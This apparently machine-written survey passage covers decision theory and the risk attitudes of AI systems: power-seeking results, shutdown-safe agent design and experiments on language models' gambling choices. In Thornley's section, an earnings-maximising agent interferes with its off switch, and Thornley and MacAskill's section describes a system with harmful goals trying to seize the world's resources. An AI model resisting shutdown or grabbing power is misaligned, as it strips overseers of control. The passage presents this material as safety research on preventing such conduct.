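An agent that would be happy with every outcome but one prefers P, because it can rule that outcome out, while an agent that wants one particular outcome prefers Q. To predict the choice, we have to know which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and always predict which one a random maximiser is more likely to choose.

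The results are more useful if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any maximiser would find this attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt required large sacrifices. The results are less informative about a world in which many powerful agents compete and seeking power is dangerous. They also don't cover agents for which avoiding power-seeking is itself a goal. The goals of real AI systems come from training, which may make some goals much more likely than others.

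### Choosing the axioms

Tarsney's conclusion about survival also relies on completeness, and Thornley proposes deliberately designing agents that violate this assumption. His proposal is part of what he calls constructive decision theory, which uses ideas from decision theory to design and train artificial agents, and so treats the axioms as design choices. For example, a designer might train a machine to have transitive preferences, which people often lack, but also to have preferential gaps.

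Thornley wants to design a machine that lets people shut it down. This is hard if the machine has complete preferences. Even if it is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one, it will have a reason to resist shutdown if the long life gets slightly better, and to seek shutdown if the short one does. Thornley therefore wants agents to have preferences between many lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths.

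Suppose an agent earns money for its user, and there is a 50% chance that the user will shut it down early. For $1, the agent could interfere with the off switch and reduce that chance to 1%.

| | Earnings if shut down early | Earnings if shut down late |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | $10 | $30 |
| Interfere with the switch | $9 | $29 |

An agent that maximises expected earnings interferes with the switch, because interfering earns an expected (0.01 × 9) + (0.99 × 29) = $28.80, while leaving it alone earns (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 30) = $20. Thornley's agent compares only lives of the same length. It leaves the switch alone, because doing so earns $1 more at either length. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent acts like a maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down. If interfering were free in this example, the agent would have no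 preference, so the protection depends on interference having some cost.

To train such agents, Thornley proposes giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, while preventing them from observing or remembering which lengths they chose before. The agents can't alternate between short and long lives, so they get the most reward by choosing at random. Thornley and his co-authors found that this worked well in simple reinforcement learners, which are much less capable than the systems people worry about.

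An agent designed this way still needs a rule to protect it from money pumps. Philosophers such as Gustafsson argue that it is irrational to let past choices affect one's preferences, as Thornley's rule does. Thornley replies that a designer only needs a machine that can make a plan and stick to it, whether or not philosophers would call it rational. That is a fair reply to the philosophers, but the committee argument means that designers would also have to check that a machine able to rewrite itself keeps both its gaps and the rule.

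Thornley also warns that an agent can be dangerous without being a maximiser. His design is meant to ensure that even an agent that cares only about making paperclips accepts shutdown, but such an agent could do a lot of damage before anyone decided to shut it down.

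## Do findings about how people choose hold for AI systems?

The arguments about exploitation concern preferences that future machines might have. Researchers can also give existing systems a choice and record what the systems pick, as psychologists have long done with people. Researchers had good reasons to expect either of two opposite results.

David Parkes and Michael Wellman wrote in 2015 that AI researchers aim to build a "synthetic homo economicus", a machine version of the perfectly rational agent in economics textbooks. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, quotes them and thinks AI systems may resemble that agent more closely than people do, although machines also have limited computing power. This is plausible for a planner whose programmers choose its utilities, but language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might pick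 up human habits of choice. In early tests by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, OpenAI's GPT-3 reproduced several human biases in classic psychology experiments, according to Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*.

### Loss aversion, framing and distorted probabilities

An agent that always takes the option with the highest expected value, or average payoff, is risk-neutral. Expected utility theory doesn't require risk neutrality, since utility need not be proportional to money. But some of the ways people depart from expected value are harder to reconcile with the theory. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described several of these in their 1979 paper on prospect theory.

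Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Suppose you win $150 if a coin lands heads and lose $100 if it lands tails. You would gain $25 on average, but many people refuse such bets. Prospect theory multiplies the loss by a number, λ, and a standard estimate of λ for people is 2.25. If we otherwise count each dollar equally, the bet is worth (0.5 × 150) − (0.5 × 2.25 × 100) = −37.5, so the theory predicts a refusal. The prize would have to exceed $225 to make the bet attractive.

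Framing effects occur when different descriptions of the same outcomes lead people to choose differently. In the best-known example, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 for certain, and another has a 1/3 chance of saving everyone and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option. But if the descriptions say that 400 people will die under the first programme, and that the second has a 1/3 chance of nobody dying, most people choose the gamble. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 1998 meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger, which found that the effect is reliable but its size depends on the task's design.

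People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between a 0.001 chance of $5,000 and a certain $5, a question that *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) also puts to language models. Both options are worth $5 on average, but people tend to take the gamble. When the same amounts are losses, they tend to accept the certain loss of $5. Someone who treated 0.001 as 0.002 would make both choices, because the gamble would seem to be worth $10 in the first case and −$10 in the second.

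### Reasoning models and conversational models

Whether a language model chooses like the textbook agent depends heavily on the kind of model. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States. Some of the models were reasoning models, which write out extended working before they answer, and others were ordinary conversational models. The researchers used three pairs of gambles that were similar but not identical to the classic ones. They varied the order of the options, whether the payoffs were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice, and asked each model ten times in each condition.

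They then measured the correlation between each model's choices and those of an agent that always takes the option with the higher expected value. A correlation of 1 means the two vary together exactly.

| Who chose | Correlation with expected-value choices |
|---|---|
| Leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.86 to 1 |
| Leading conversational models | below 0.5 |
| People | 0.14 |

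The figure for people is low partly because the researchers chose gambles on which people are known to depart from expected value. Conversational models did not match people closely either, and even the closest of the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.42 with the human choices. Changing the order or the framing affected conversational models more than it affected people, and hardly affected reasoning models. Framing can therefore affect a conversational model in a different way from how it affects people.

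Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with lists of past payoffs. For example, instead of "70% chance of $100", a model might see a list of 20 payoffs, 15 of them $100 and five of them $0. This moved the leading models' choices away from expected value, and conversational models shifted much further than reasoning models. It moved people's choices closer to expected value. Some of the models' shift may be a sensible response to a small sample, since 15 out of 20 is 75%, not 70%.

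Loss aversion mostly fails to carry over from humans to AI systems. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated the loss-aversion coefficient λ for a range of models and got values between 0.88 and 1.59, where 1 means no loss aversion. Most of these models were still cautious, choosing a gamble over a sure payment with the same expected value only 11% to 38% of the time. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), models took part in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. The models bid too little, and describing the payoffs as losses made them bid even less, which is the opposite of what loss aversion would suggest.

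### Are the choices consistent?

An agent can be cautious and still have consistent preferences, so researchers have also tested the axioms of expected utility directly. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models satisfied the axioms more often when they could think before answering. The researchers judged that models were too inconsistent to have measurable preferences when they couldn't think first, so they used only Qwen3-4B, a small thinking model, for the rest of their analysis. When choosing between a sure payment and a gamble, it switched sharply to the gamble at about the point where the gamble had the higher expected value. It showed almost no distortion of probabilities and little loss aversion.

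This model still had one strong human tendency, which was to favour a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning over one with unknown odds. Its consistency was also easy to disturb. If the prompt told it to feel even mild fear, it never gambled.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, are more positive about models that don't think first. They asked 12 such models to choose between two investment portfolios, giving only the letter of their choice. Each portfolio had an expected return, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the return varies. The researchers assumed that each model scores a portfolio as

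V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk-averse, with β ranging from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) to about 0.011 for Ministral 3 (8B). This is a big enough difference to change which portfolio a customer ends up with, as in this example:

| Portfolio | Expected return | Standard deviation | Score if β = 0.003 | Score if β = 0.011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
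| A | 8% | 15% | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| B | 14% | 35% | 9.7 | −1.6 |

Every model ranked a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk above a worse one, and the models' preferences rarely formed cycles. The models were least consistent when something irrelevant changed. When two portfolios were identical, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always picked the same letter, though they should have picked each about half the time. This bias is harmless when the options are identical, but it could decide the choice when they are nearly equal. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both originals also changed how strongly the models favoured one of them.

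Part of the disagreement with Tak and colleagues comes from a difference in method. Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results before testing for cycles, which removes the effect of position. Someone who asks a model only once doesn't get this correction, so the model's choices may be less consistent in use than they were in the experiment.

### Newer models, larger stakes and other people's money

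Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, looked at how attitudes to risk have changed between generations of models. Their basic gamble pays 20 tokens with 50% probability and nothing otherwise, an average of 10 tokens. They had each model choose between this gamble and sure payments of 5 to 15 tokens, and estimated the payment at which it switched from the gamble to the sure amount. A model that takes the gamble over 9 tokens but not over 10 has a switching point of about 9.5, which they count as risk-neutral.

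GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, so the newer models were closer to risk-neutral. They were also much less sensitive to wording and order. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both differences arise because newer models are more likely to calculate the expected value, which is the same however the question is phrased.

But models that were risk-neutral over a few tokens were not always risk-neutral in other choices. The researchers also tested gambles over money, with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at the smallest payoffs, but at the largest it would accept a sure amount about 8% below the gamble's average. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, this discount rose from about 5% to about 15%. Some models also became more cautious when choosing on behalf of a person. The table gives the switching point in tokens for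 four of the nine models.

| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a person | Choosing for another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

In 13 more realistic scenarios, most models still chose by expected value, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. One scenario asked the model to choose how much freedom it would have. Under one set of rules, it could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review. Under another, it had an equal chance of being allowed 80 or 10, an average of 45. Opus 5 chose the 14, explaining that it did not consider autonomy the right thing to maximise. Other models calculated which option offered more autonomy on average and chose it.

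Opus 5's choice is consistent with expected utility theory, since an agent that attaches no value to extra autonomy has no reason to gamble for more. Maximising the number in the question, as some models did, assumes that the number measures what matters. That is probably a simplifying assumption for a bet of a few dollars, but it could be naive for a pension fund, where a shortfall does more damage than a surplus does good. In the investment scenario, even GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse.

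### Learning from evidence

An agent that maximises expected utility also needs sensible probabilities. Suppose a protein is equally likely to belong to class A or class B, and a test is positive for 80% of class A and 20% of class B. After one positive result, the probability of class A should be 0.8. After two independent positive results, it should be 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 0.94. Updating probabilities this way is called Bayesian inference.

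Psychologists have found that people often do this badly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether language models do better. In one task, the model had to identify which of eight possible classes an invented protein belonged to. It had the probability of every test result for each class and could choose which of six experiments to run. In another, it played Twenty Questions to identify an animal, and the researchers checked whether its final probabilities were consistent with its own estimates of how likely each answer was.

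When they had to answer without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian program did. With reasoning turned on, the three models that supported it were close to exact on the protein task, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program.

The researchers then made the protein task harder, so that no simple formula gave the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one, and it sometimes reported made-up results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and its answers were nearly exact. For this kind of problem, whether a system updates like a rational agent depends heavily on having time to reason and suitable tools.

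### Why do the experiments disagree?

Buchanan and Foster found that every model they tested was risk-averse, while the other experiments found many that were close to risk-neutral. The type of model explains some of this difference, because Buchanan and Foster excluded thinking. It can't explain all of it, because Mikaelson and colleagues ran their comparison of OpenAI models without a separate reasoning mode, and GPT-5.6 was still risk-neutral. Buchanan and Foster's models were also mostly older or smaller.

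The results also depend on the task. One multiplication is enough to compare a sure payment with a simple gamble, but a portfolio's return and standard deviation don't determine a single right choice. Asking about investments may also prompt the cautious advice common in writing about them. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that this is one reason otherwise neutral models became cautious in their investment scenario.

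In some experiments, the prompt accounts for most of the result. Dubedy had GPT-4.1 play a slot machine as a rich, middle-income or poor person. It played an average of 37 rounds as the poor person and about one as the rich person. Dubedy compares this with prospect theory, in which people take more risks when they see themselves as facing a loss. But Dubedy had instructed the rich character to "preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk" and the poor one to "take calculated risks", so the model could have produced this pattern by following its instructions, without any human-like attitude to losses.

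A finding about how people choose is a poor guide to what a particular AI system will do. A risk-neutral model is also a poor guide to other AI systems. Someone who needs to know how a system handles risk has to test that system, preferably with the stakes, instructions and thinking time it will have in use.

### Three explanations of human-like results

Some models do sometimes choose as people do, and researchers have proposed several reasons. Models may imitate the human choices in the text they learn from. They may acquire human preferences when developers train them to give answers that people rate highly. Or they may take shortcuts because, like people, they have limited computation to spend on each answer. These explanations lead to different predictions:

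| Explanation | If the wording changes | If the training changes | If the model can think for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of text | The bias weakens on unfamiliar versions of a problem | The bias depends mainly on the text the model learned from | No reliable improvement, since human text contains both errors and careful reasoning |
| Training on human ratings | The bias survives if raters would like the same answer | The bias appears or grows after this training | Little improvement, unless raters also rewarded careful calculation |
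| Limited computation | The bias grows when the wording makes the calculation harder | Practice at calculation reduces the bias | The bias shrinks |

The best evidence for imitation comes from editing a familiar question. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a model called Jev a framing problem in its original form and in an edited version. In the original, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability that Jev assigned to the risky option by 34 percentage points, a shift in the same direction as people's. In the edited version, it lowered that probability by 11 points. A general human-like attitude to losses should not reverse when the question is edited, but a learned response to a well-known question might. Such learned responses can't explain every framing effect, since Ge and colleagues found large ones in conversational models without using the classic gambles.

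Studies of training also suggest that a model's biases come partly from the text it first learned from. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, influenced its pattern of biases more than later training on instructions did. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out in *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) that a model with such biases is not failing at the goal its developers trained it for. A model trained to predict human text can succeed by predicting human errors, although we then judge its answers by a different standard.

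The evidence about human ratings is weaker. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) looked for three human biases in models from the GPT-3, Mistral and T5 families. One was the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option changes how people choose between two others. The biases were stronger in models that had received further training after pretraining. But these models included Flan-T5, which was trained on examples of instructions and answers, not on human ratings, so ratings can't be the only cause. The results are compatible with those on pretraining, since later training could strengthen an existing tendency.

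Buchanan and Foster used further training to give Llama 3.1 (8B) a target β of 0.0045, and then measured 0.00456 on portfolios it had not seen in training. The training also nearly eliminated the model's preference for one letter when the portfolios were identical. A developer can therefore choose a model's attitude to risk, at least within a narrow task. The result doesn't show whether ratings produced the attitude that other models already have.

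Limited computation explains the largest improvements. Tak and colleagues found that thinking made models more consistent, and Filbry and colleagues found that it made models' updating far more accurate. Ge and colleagues compared closely related versions of the same open models and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning was the main difference between the two groups. Mikaelson and colleagues found that older models were closer to risk-neutral when they could see all the sure amounts together or write out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

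Even so, difficulty with arithmetic doesn't explain everything. Mikaelson and colleagues examined 13,538 answers in which older and newer models rejected the option with the higher expected value. Most of the models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers, and that value was rarely wrong. Older models were more likely to choose based on details of the scenario instead of the calculation. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose, but these answers show that the models could calculate expected value. Ge and colleagues also found that asking for a one-sentence explanation usually brought choices closer to expected value than asking for a mathematical one, which we wouldn't expect if more calculation always helped.

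The three explanations can all be partly true. A conversational model might repeat a familiar answer because it has no time to work out a better one. More thinking time would then help, even though the bias came from human text. To separate the causes, researchers would have to vary the training text, the later training and the thinking time independently, but most existing experiments compare finished models that differ in several of these ways at once.

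### Can the tests be trusted?

Using new numbers, as Ge and colleagues did, reduces the risk that a model is reciting an answer, but the model can still be sensitive to wording. This can matter as much when models give advice as when they choose between gambles. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), users asked whether to go ahead with an important decision. One version of a question might give a 70% chance that the action would lead to a good outcome, and another a 30% chance that it would not. Across seven models, changing the wording altered the type of recommendation in about a third of the matched sets of questions. The models rarely reversed their advice, and most changes were to or from an uncertain answer.

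The order of the options can even affect whether a model answers. Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because it refused so many questions. In the scenario about autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. An experiment that used only one order would have been very misleading.

A model's statements about risk may also not match its actions. In Dubedy's slot-machine experiment, GPT-4.1 rated the risk in each round and chose how much to bet. When it played the poor character, it tended to bet less when it rated the risk higher (a correlation of −0.41), even though it usually described its strategy as risk-seeking. The small bets may reflect a small balance, but the rating alone would have been a poor guide to the amount at stake. Most of the other experiments used hypothetical payoffs, and Mikaelson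 and colleagues cite evidence that models' stated preferences correlate only weakly with what they do as agents. Hypothetical choices can be misleading for people too, since people become more cautious when real money is involved.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one subject when they test AI systems. In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, each of the 360 people was a separate subject. Ten answers from the same model show how much that model's answers vary, but not how much models differ from one another. Several models from one developer may not be independent either, because they can share data and training methods.

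A model's consistency can also depend on whether related questions are asked together. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film getting a review score of at least 90% or at least 95%. The first can't be less likely than the second. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, more than half of the sets of answers broke the laws of probability for nearly every combination of model and rule. When they asked about all the events in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30.

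Each conversation can therefore be nearly consistent even when the model is inconsistent across conversations. Suppose a company uses one model to trade in thousands of separate conversations. If the model gives an event a probability of 0.6 in one conversation and gives its opposite 0.5 in another, someone can sell it a bet on each that pays $1 if it wins, for a total of $1.10. Exactly one will pay out, so the company is certain to lose 10 cents. Filbry and colleagues suggest giving such systems an explicit record of their beliefs to carry from one conversation to the next.

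## Does advice for one human chooser suit a machine that chooses many times?

The company in that example also has to decide how much risk its model should take. Most advice in decision theory is for one person making one decision. The company's model may make the same decision thousands of times, for thousands of people, and this can change which attitude to risk makes sense.

### One bet or a hundred

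In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described a bet he had offered some colleagues at lunch. The colleague would win $200 or lose $100 on a coin toss. One of them refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take 100 such bets.

A single bet gains $50 on average, but half the time it loses $100, and a person who needs that $100 for the rent has good reason to refuse. With 100 bets and w wins, the total is

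200w − 100(100 − w) = 300w − 10,000

This is negative only if w is 33 or less. If the tosses are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 2,300. The average gain is $5,000.

Samuelson thought his colleague was mistaken. The chance of losing had fallen, but the largest possible loss had grown to $10,000, and someone who maximises expected utility has to consider both. He proved that if such a person would refuse one bet at every level of wealth they might reach during the series, they must also refuse the series. Whatever happens in the first 99 bets, they would rather skip the last one, so they prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, they prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

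Bernoulli's idea that extra money matters less the richer one is can explain some caution, but with ordinary utility functions it rarely leads anyone to refuse such a small bet. If utility is the square root of wealth, a person refuses only if they have less than $112.50. A person who refuses at every level of wealth must value extra money very little:

1. Let L be the utility they would lose by losing $100. Since they refuse the bet, winning $200 must be worth less than L.
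2. They would also refuse if they were $200 richer. So a second $200 is worth less than the last $100 of the first $200, and therefore less than half of L.
3. A third $200 is worth less than a quarter of L, and so on. However much they win, the total is worth less than 2L.

Losing $200 lowers their utility by at least 2L, so they must refuse an even chance of losing $200 or winning $20,000. Very few people would refuse that bet.

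Lara Buchak's theory fits the colleague better. It values a bet by starting with the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. For a cautious person, the weight might be the square of the probability. One bet is worth −$100 + (0.5² × $300) = −$25, so this person refuses it. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, calculates that 100 independent bets are worth about $4,005 to the same person, who would accept any series of three or more.

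### The moral proxy problem

A machine that chooses on someone's behalf could follow either of the colleague's answers. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls such a machine a moral proxy and asks whose proxy it should be. It could act for the individual user, or for whoever would have made the decision if the machine did not exist. It could also act for a designer or regulator who controls many machines and therefore sees the combined results of a policy, rather than the single choice that the user sees.

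In Thoma's first case, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Going to the second would save 1.5 people on average, but many people would choose the first, and Thoma thinks this choice is neither irrational nor immoral.

Suppose a designer has to set one policy for 100 such emergencies. Choosing the second accident over the first gives an even chance of saving two more people or one fewer, so the arithmetic is the same as for Samuelson's bet. Always choosing the second saves 150 people on average, with only about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100, so the cautious policy of always choosing the first now looks unreasonable.

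Thoma's second case concerns a self-driving car approaching a person who is stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of crashing and killing two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such incidents, staying would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes would kill 200. The chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250 is only about 0.7%.

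Thoma concludes that a proxy for users should sometimes be risk-averse, or should at least let users choose a cautious setting. A proxy for designers or regulators should be risk-neutral in each choice, because this almost certainly leads to better results overall. These positions are consistent because users face different decisions from designers and regulators.

The designer's argument requires more choices when the risky option is only slightly better on average. Thoma also considers a version of the rescue case in which the chance of saving three people is only 34%. Choosing the second accident then saves 1.02 people on average, still more than one. But over 100 emergencies, this policy would save fewer people than the cautious one about 46% of the time. It would take roughly 27,000 emergencies to bring that figure down to 1%.

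### Why maximising expected utility doesn't settle it

Programmers who have the machine maximise expected utility are usually taking the designer's side, even if they hope to avoid taking sides. Thoma points out that the utility function in an artificial agent usually measures how fully the agent achieves its goals. If every life counts equally, saving three people has three times the utility of saving one, so the machine will always go to the second accident, as the designer would prefer.

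The programmers could represent the user's caution by giving each additional life saved less utility than the one before. But if the machine then rejected the gamble however many people it had already saved, Samuelson's theorem implies that it would also have to reject 100 gambles together, so no single utility function can reject the one gamble in this way and accept the 100. The programmers could write one function for the user and another for the regulator, but they would still have to decide which one to install.

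This also makes it harder to share responsibility. It seems unfair to blame designers if cautious cars, built to suit their users, cause more deaths overall, or to blame local officials if the risk-neutral rescue systems they used often save nobody when they could have saved someone. Thoma grants that users decide whether to use a machine at all, but thinks they can reasonably refuse responsibility for a feature that makes sense only as part of a policy for everyone.

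### When copies make the same mistake

Thoma's calculations assume that the outcomes are independent. This is reasonable for coin tosses, but less so for copies of one program. If a fault makes one car misjudge the speed of traffic in heavy rain, every car with the same software may make the same mistake in the same storm. Trading programs that run on the same model may all buy the same shares just before the price falls.

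In the extreme case, one coin toss decides all 100 of Samuelson's bets. The total is then either a gain of $20,000 or a loss of $10,000, with equal probability. The average gain is still $5,000, but the chance of an overall loss is 50%, the same as for one bet. By Buchak's formula, with the same weights as before, the series is worth −10,000 + (0.5² × 30,000) = −$2,500. This is 100 times the value of a single bet, so repetition brings no benefit.

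We can weaken the independence assumption gradually. Suppose there is some chance that a shared fault makes a single toss decide every outcome, and that otherwise the tosses are independent.

| Chance that one toss decides all 100 bets | Average gain | Chance of an overall loss | Value to the cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5,000 | 0.04% | $4,005 |
| 10% | $5,000 | 5% | $2,769 |
| 38% | $5,000 | 19% | about $0 |
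| 50% | $5,000 | 25% | −$874 |
| 100% | $5,000 | 50% | −$2,500 |

For this person, independence is a simplifying assumption as long as the chance of a shared outcome is below 38%, because they accept the series either way, and a naive assumption above that. But the chance of a loss rises more than a hundredfold when the chance of a shared outcome goes from zero to 10%. A regulator who has to keep the chance of disaster below 1% could not treat the outcomes as independent even at 10%.

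If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, Thoma's conflict disappears in this example. A designer as cautious as the users has the same reason to refuse the whole series as each user has to refuse one bet. The case for making a machine risk-neutral therefore depends on whether its copies tend to fail together, as well as on how many choices they make.

Copies can also share a mistaken estimate of the odds. Suppose a model puts the chance of winning at 50% when it is really 30%. Each bet then loses $10 on average. Over 100 bets, the chance of an overall loss is about 78%, even if the outcomes are independent, and it rises towards certainty with more bets. A person who misjudges the odds once can lose only $100, but a company whose model misjudges them repeats the error in every copy.

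### People can group their choices too

People and machines may differ less in this respect than they seem to, because people also face similar risks repeatedly, such as whether to take an unreliable train to work. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma imagines someone who is offered Samuelson's bet once a day for 100 days. If they consider each day separately, they refuse every time and give up an almost certain gain, but if they make a plan at the start and stick to it, they accept every time. She argues that cautious people who plan this way should act almost like maximisers of expected utility, because each risk is one of many in their lives.

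In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao extends this argument to moral choices that a person may face only once. For example, an official might choose between a treatment programme that will certainly save 400 of 1,000 patients and one that has an even chance of saving all 1,000 or none. The official may never face this choice again, but it belongs to the long series of risky decisions that people make collectively. According to Zhao, all but the most risk-averse people would want everyone in that series to choose the option with the highest expected value, so the official should choose it too. Wilkinson (2021) argues in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that such arguments do not refute theories that permit risk aversion.

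If Zhao is right, people and machines should often get the same advice. But the official doesn't control what other officials do and has to be persuaded to think of the decision as part of a group, whereas a designer who installs one program in 10,000 machines actually makes all those decisions together. Thoma accepts that people should perhaps be risk-neutral about risks they take very often. In the rescue and driving cases, though, each person faces the choice rarely, if ever, and the stakes are high.

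### Whose attitude to risk should count?

Another objection is that users are entitled to have a machine respect their attitude to risk, whatever the overall results. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) give the example of Nate and Kate, who both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. They have a 50% chance of getting into the fashionable restaurant and a guaranteed table at the mediocre one. Nate takes the chance, while Kate chooses the guaranteed table. An assistant that knew only how much they liked each restaurant could not book correctly for both.

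Clatterbuck and her co-authors distinguish two ways to think of an AI assistant. If it is a proxy, it should copy its user's attitude to risk. If it is an off-the-shelf tool, its developers should set or tightly limit that attitude to get good results. Human professionals differ in a similar way, since a personal assistant follows the client's instructions, while a lawyer must also follow the profession's rules.

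One proposal is that a machine should be cautious when it doesn't know what its user wants. Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* describes the general principle that we should defer to another person's attitude to risk if we know it and avoid risk if we don't. He objects to applying this principle to decisions that mainly affect future generations. Caution can also do harm when a machine applies it to everyone. *Position* (2025), a paper on medical advice from language models, argues that overly cautious answers are dangerous. Existing models don't follow a common rule, since only some of those Mikaelson and colleagues tested were more cautious on a person's behalf.

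The user's claim is strongest when the user bears the risk. If 100 customers each let a model stake $100 on Samuelson's bet, the company can't justify one customer's loss by pointing out that customers as a group gained $5,000. Each customer still had an even chance of losing $100. Samuelson similarly pointed out that an insurance company protects its owners by dividing risks among more people, not just by adding more risks. If the 100 customers agreed to share their winnings and losses equally, each could expect to gain $50 with only a 0.04% chance of losing anything. Taking part would then be worth about $40 to the cautious person, instead of −$25.

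The rescue centre has no such solution, because nobody can share out deaths in this way. The user's claim is also weaker in Thoma's driving case, where the passenger is safe whatever the car does. The pedestrian and the occupants of the other car might die, and they did not choose the car's settings.

### Machines that stay cautious however often they choose

A recent proposal gives a machine one attitude to its own resources and another to its user's. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill recommend training AI systems to be risk-averse about money and computing power of their own. Their aim is to make it cheap to strike bargains with a system that has harmful goals. If a risk-neutral system thought it had a 50% chance of seizing all the world's resources, people would have to offer it more than half of them to stop it trying. Thornley and MacAskill instead suggest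 a utility function such as

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars. This system would give up the attempt in return for $394, even if it thought there was only a 51% chance that people would pay.

With this function, the system's wealth does not affect its attitude to a gamble, so Samuelson's theorem applies in full. The system would pay up to $35.54 to avoid Samuelson's bet once, and up to $3,554 to avoid 100 independent bets. This would be a serious fault in a human investor, but Thornley and MacAskill see it as an advantage here, because many copies of the system could not conclude that they would do better if they all gambled. Its trainers also don't need to know whether each copy counts the other copies' money as its own.

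A system this cautious would manage other people's savings poorly if it treated them like its own money. Thornley and MacAskill therefore propose paying it in a way that rewards whatever attitude to risk the user wants, much as hedge funds use bonuses to get cautious traders to take more risk with the fund's money.

Early experiments suggest that the two attitudes are hard to separate. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to behave like a character with this utility function (*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*). In the two Gemma models, the caution spread strongly to decisions about computing time and more weakly to decisions about a user's money. The larger one also turned down gambles that the intended character would have accepted.
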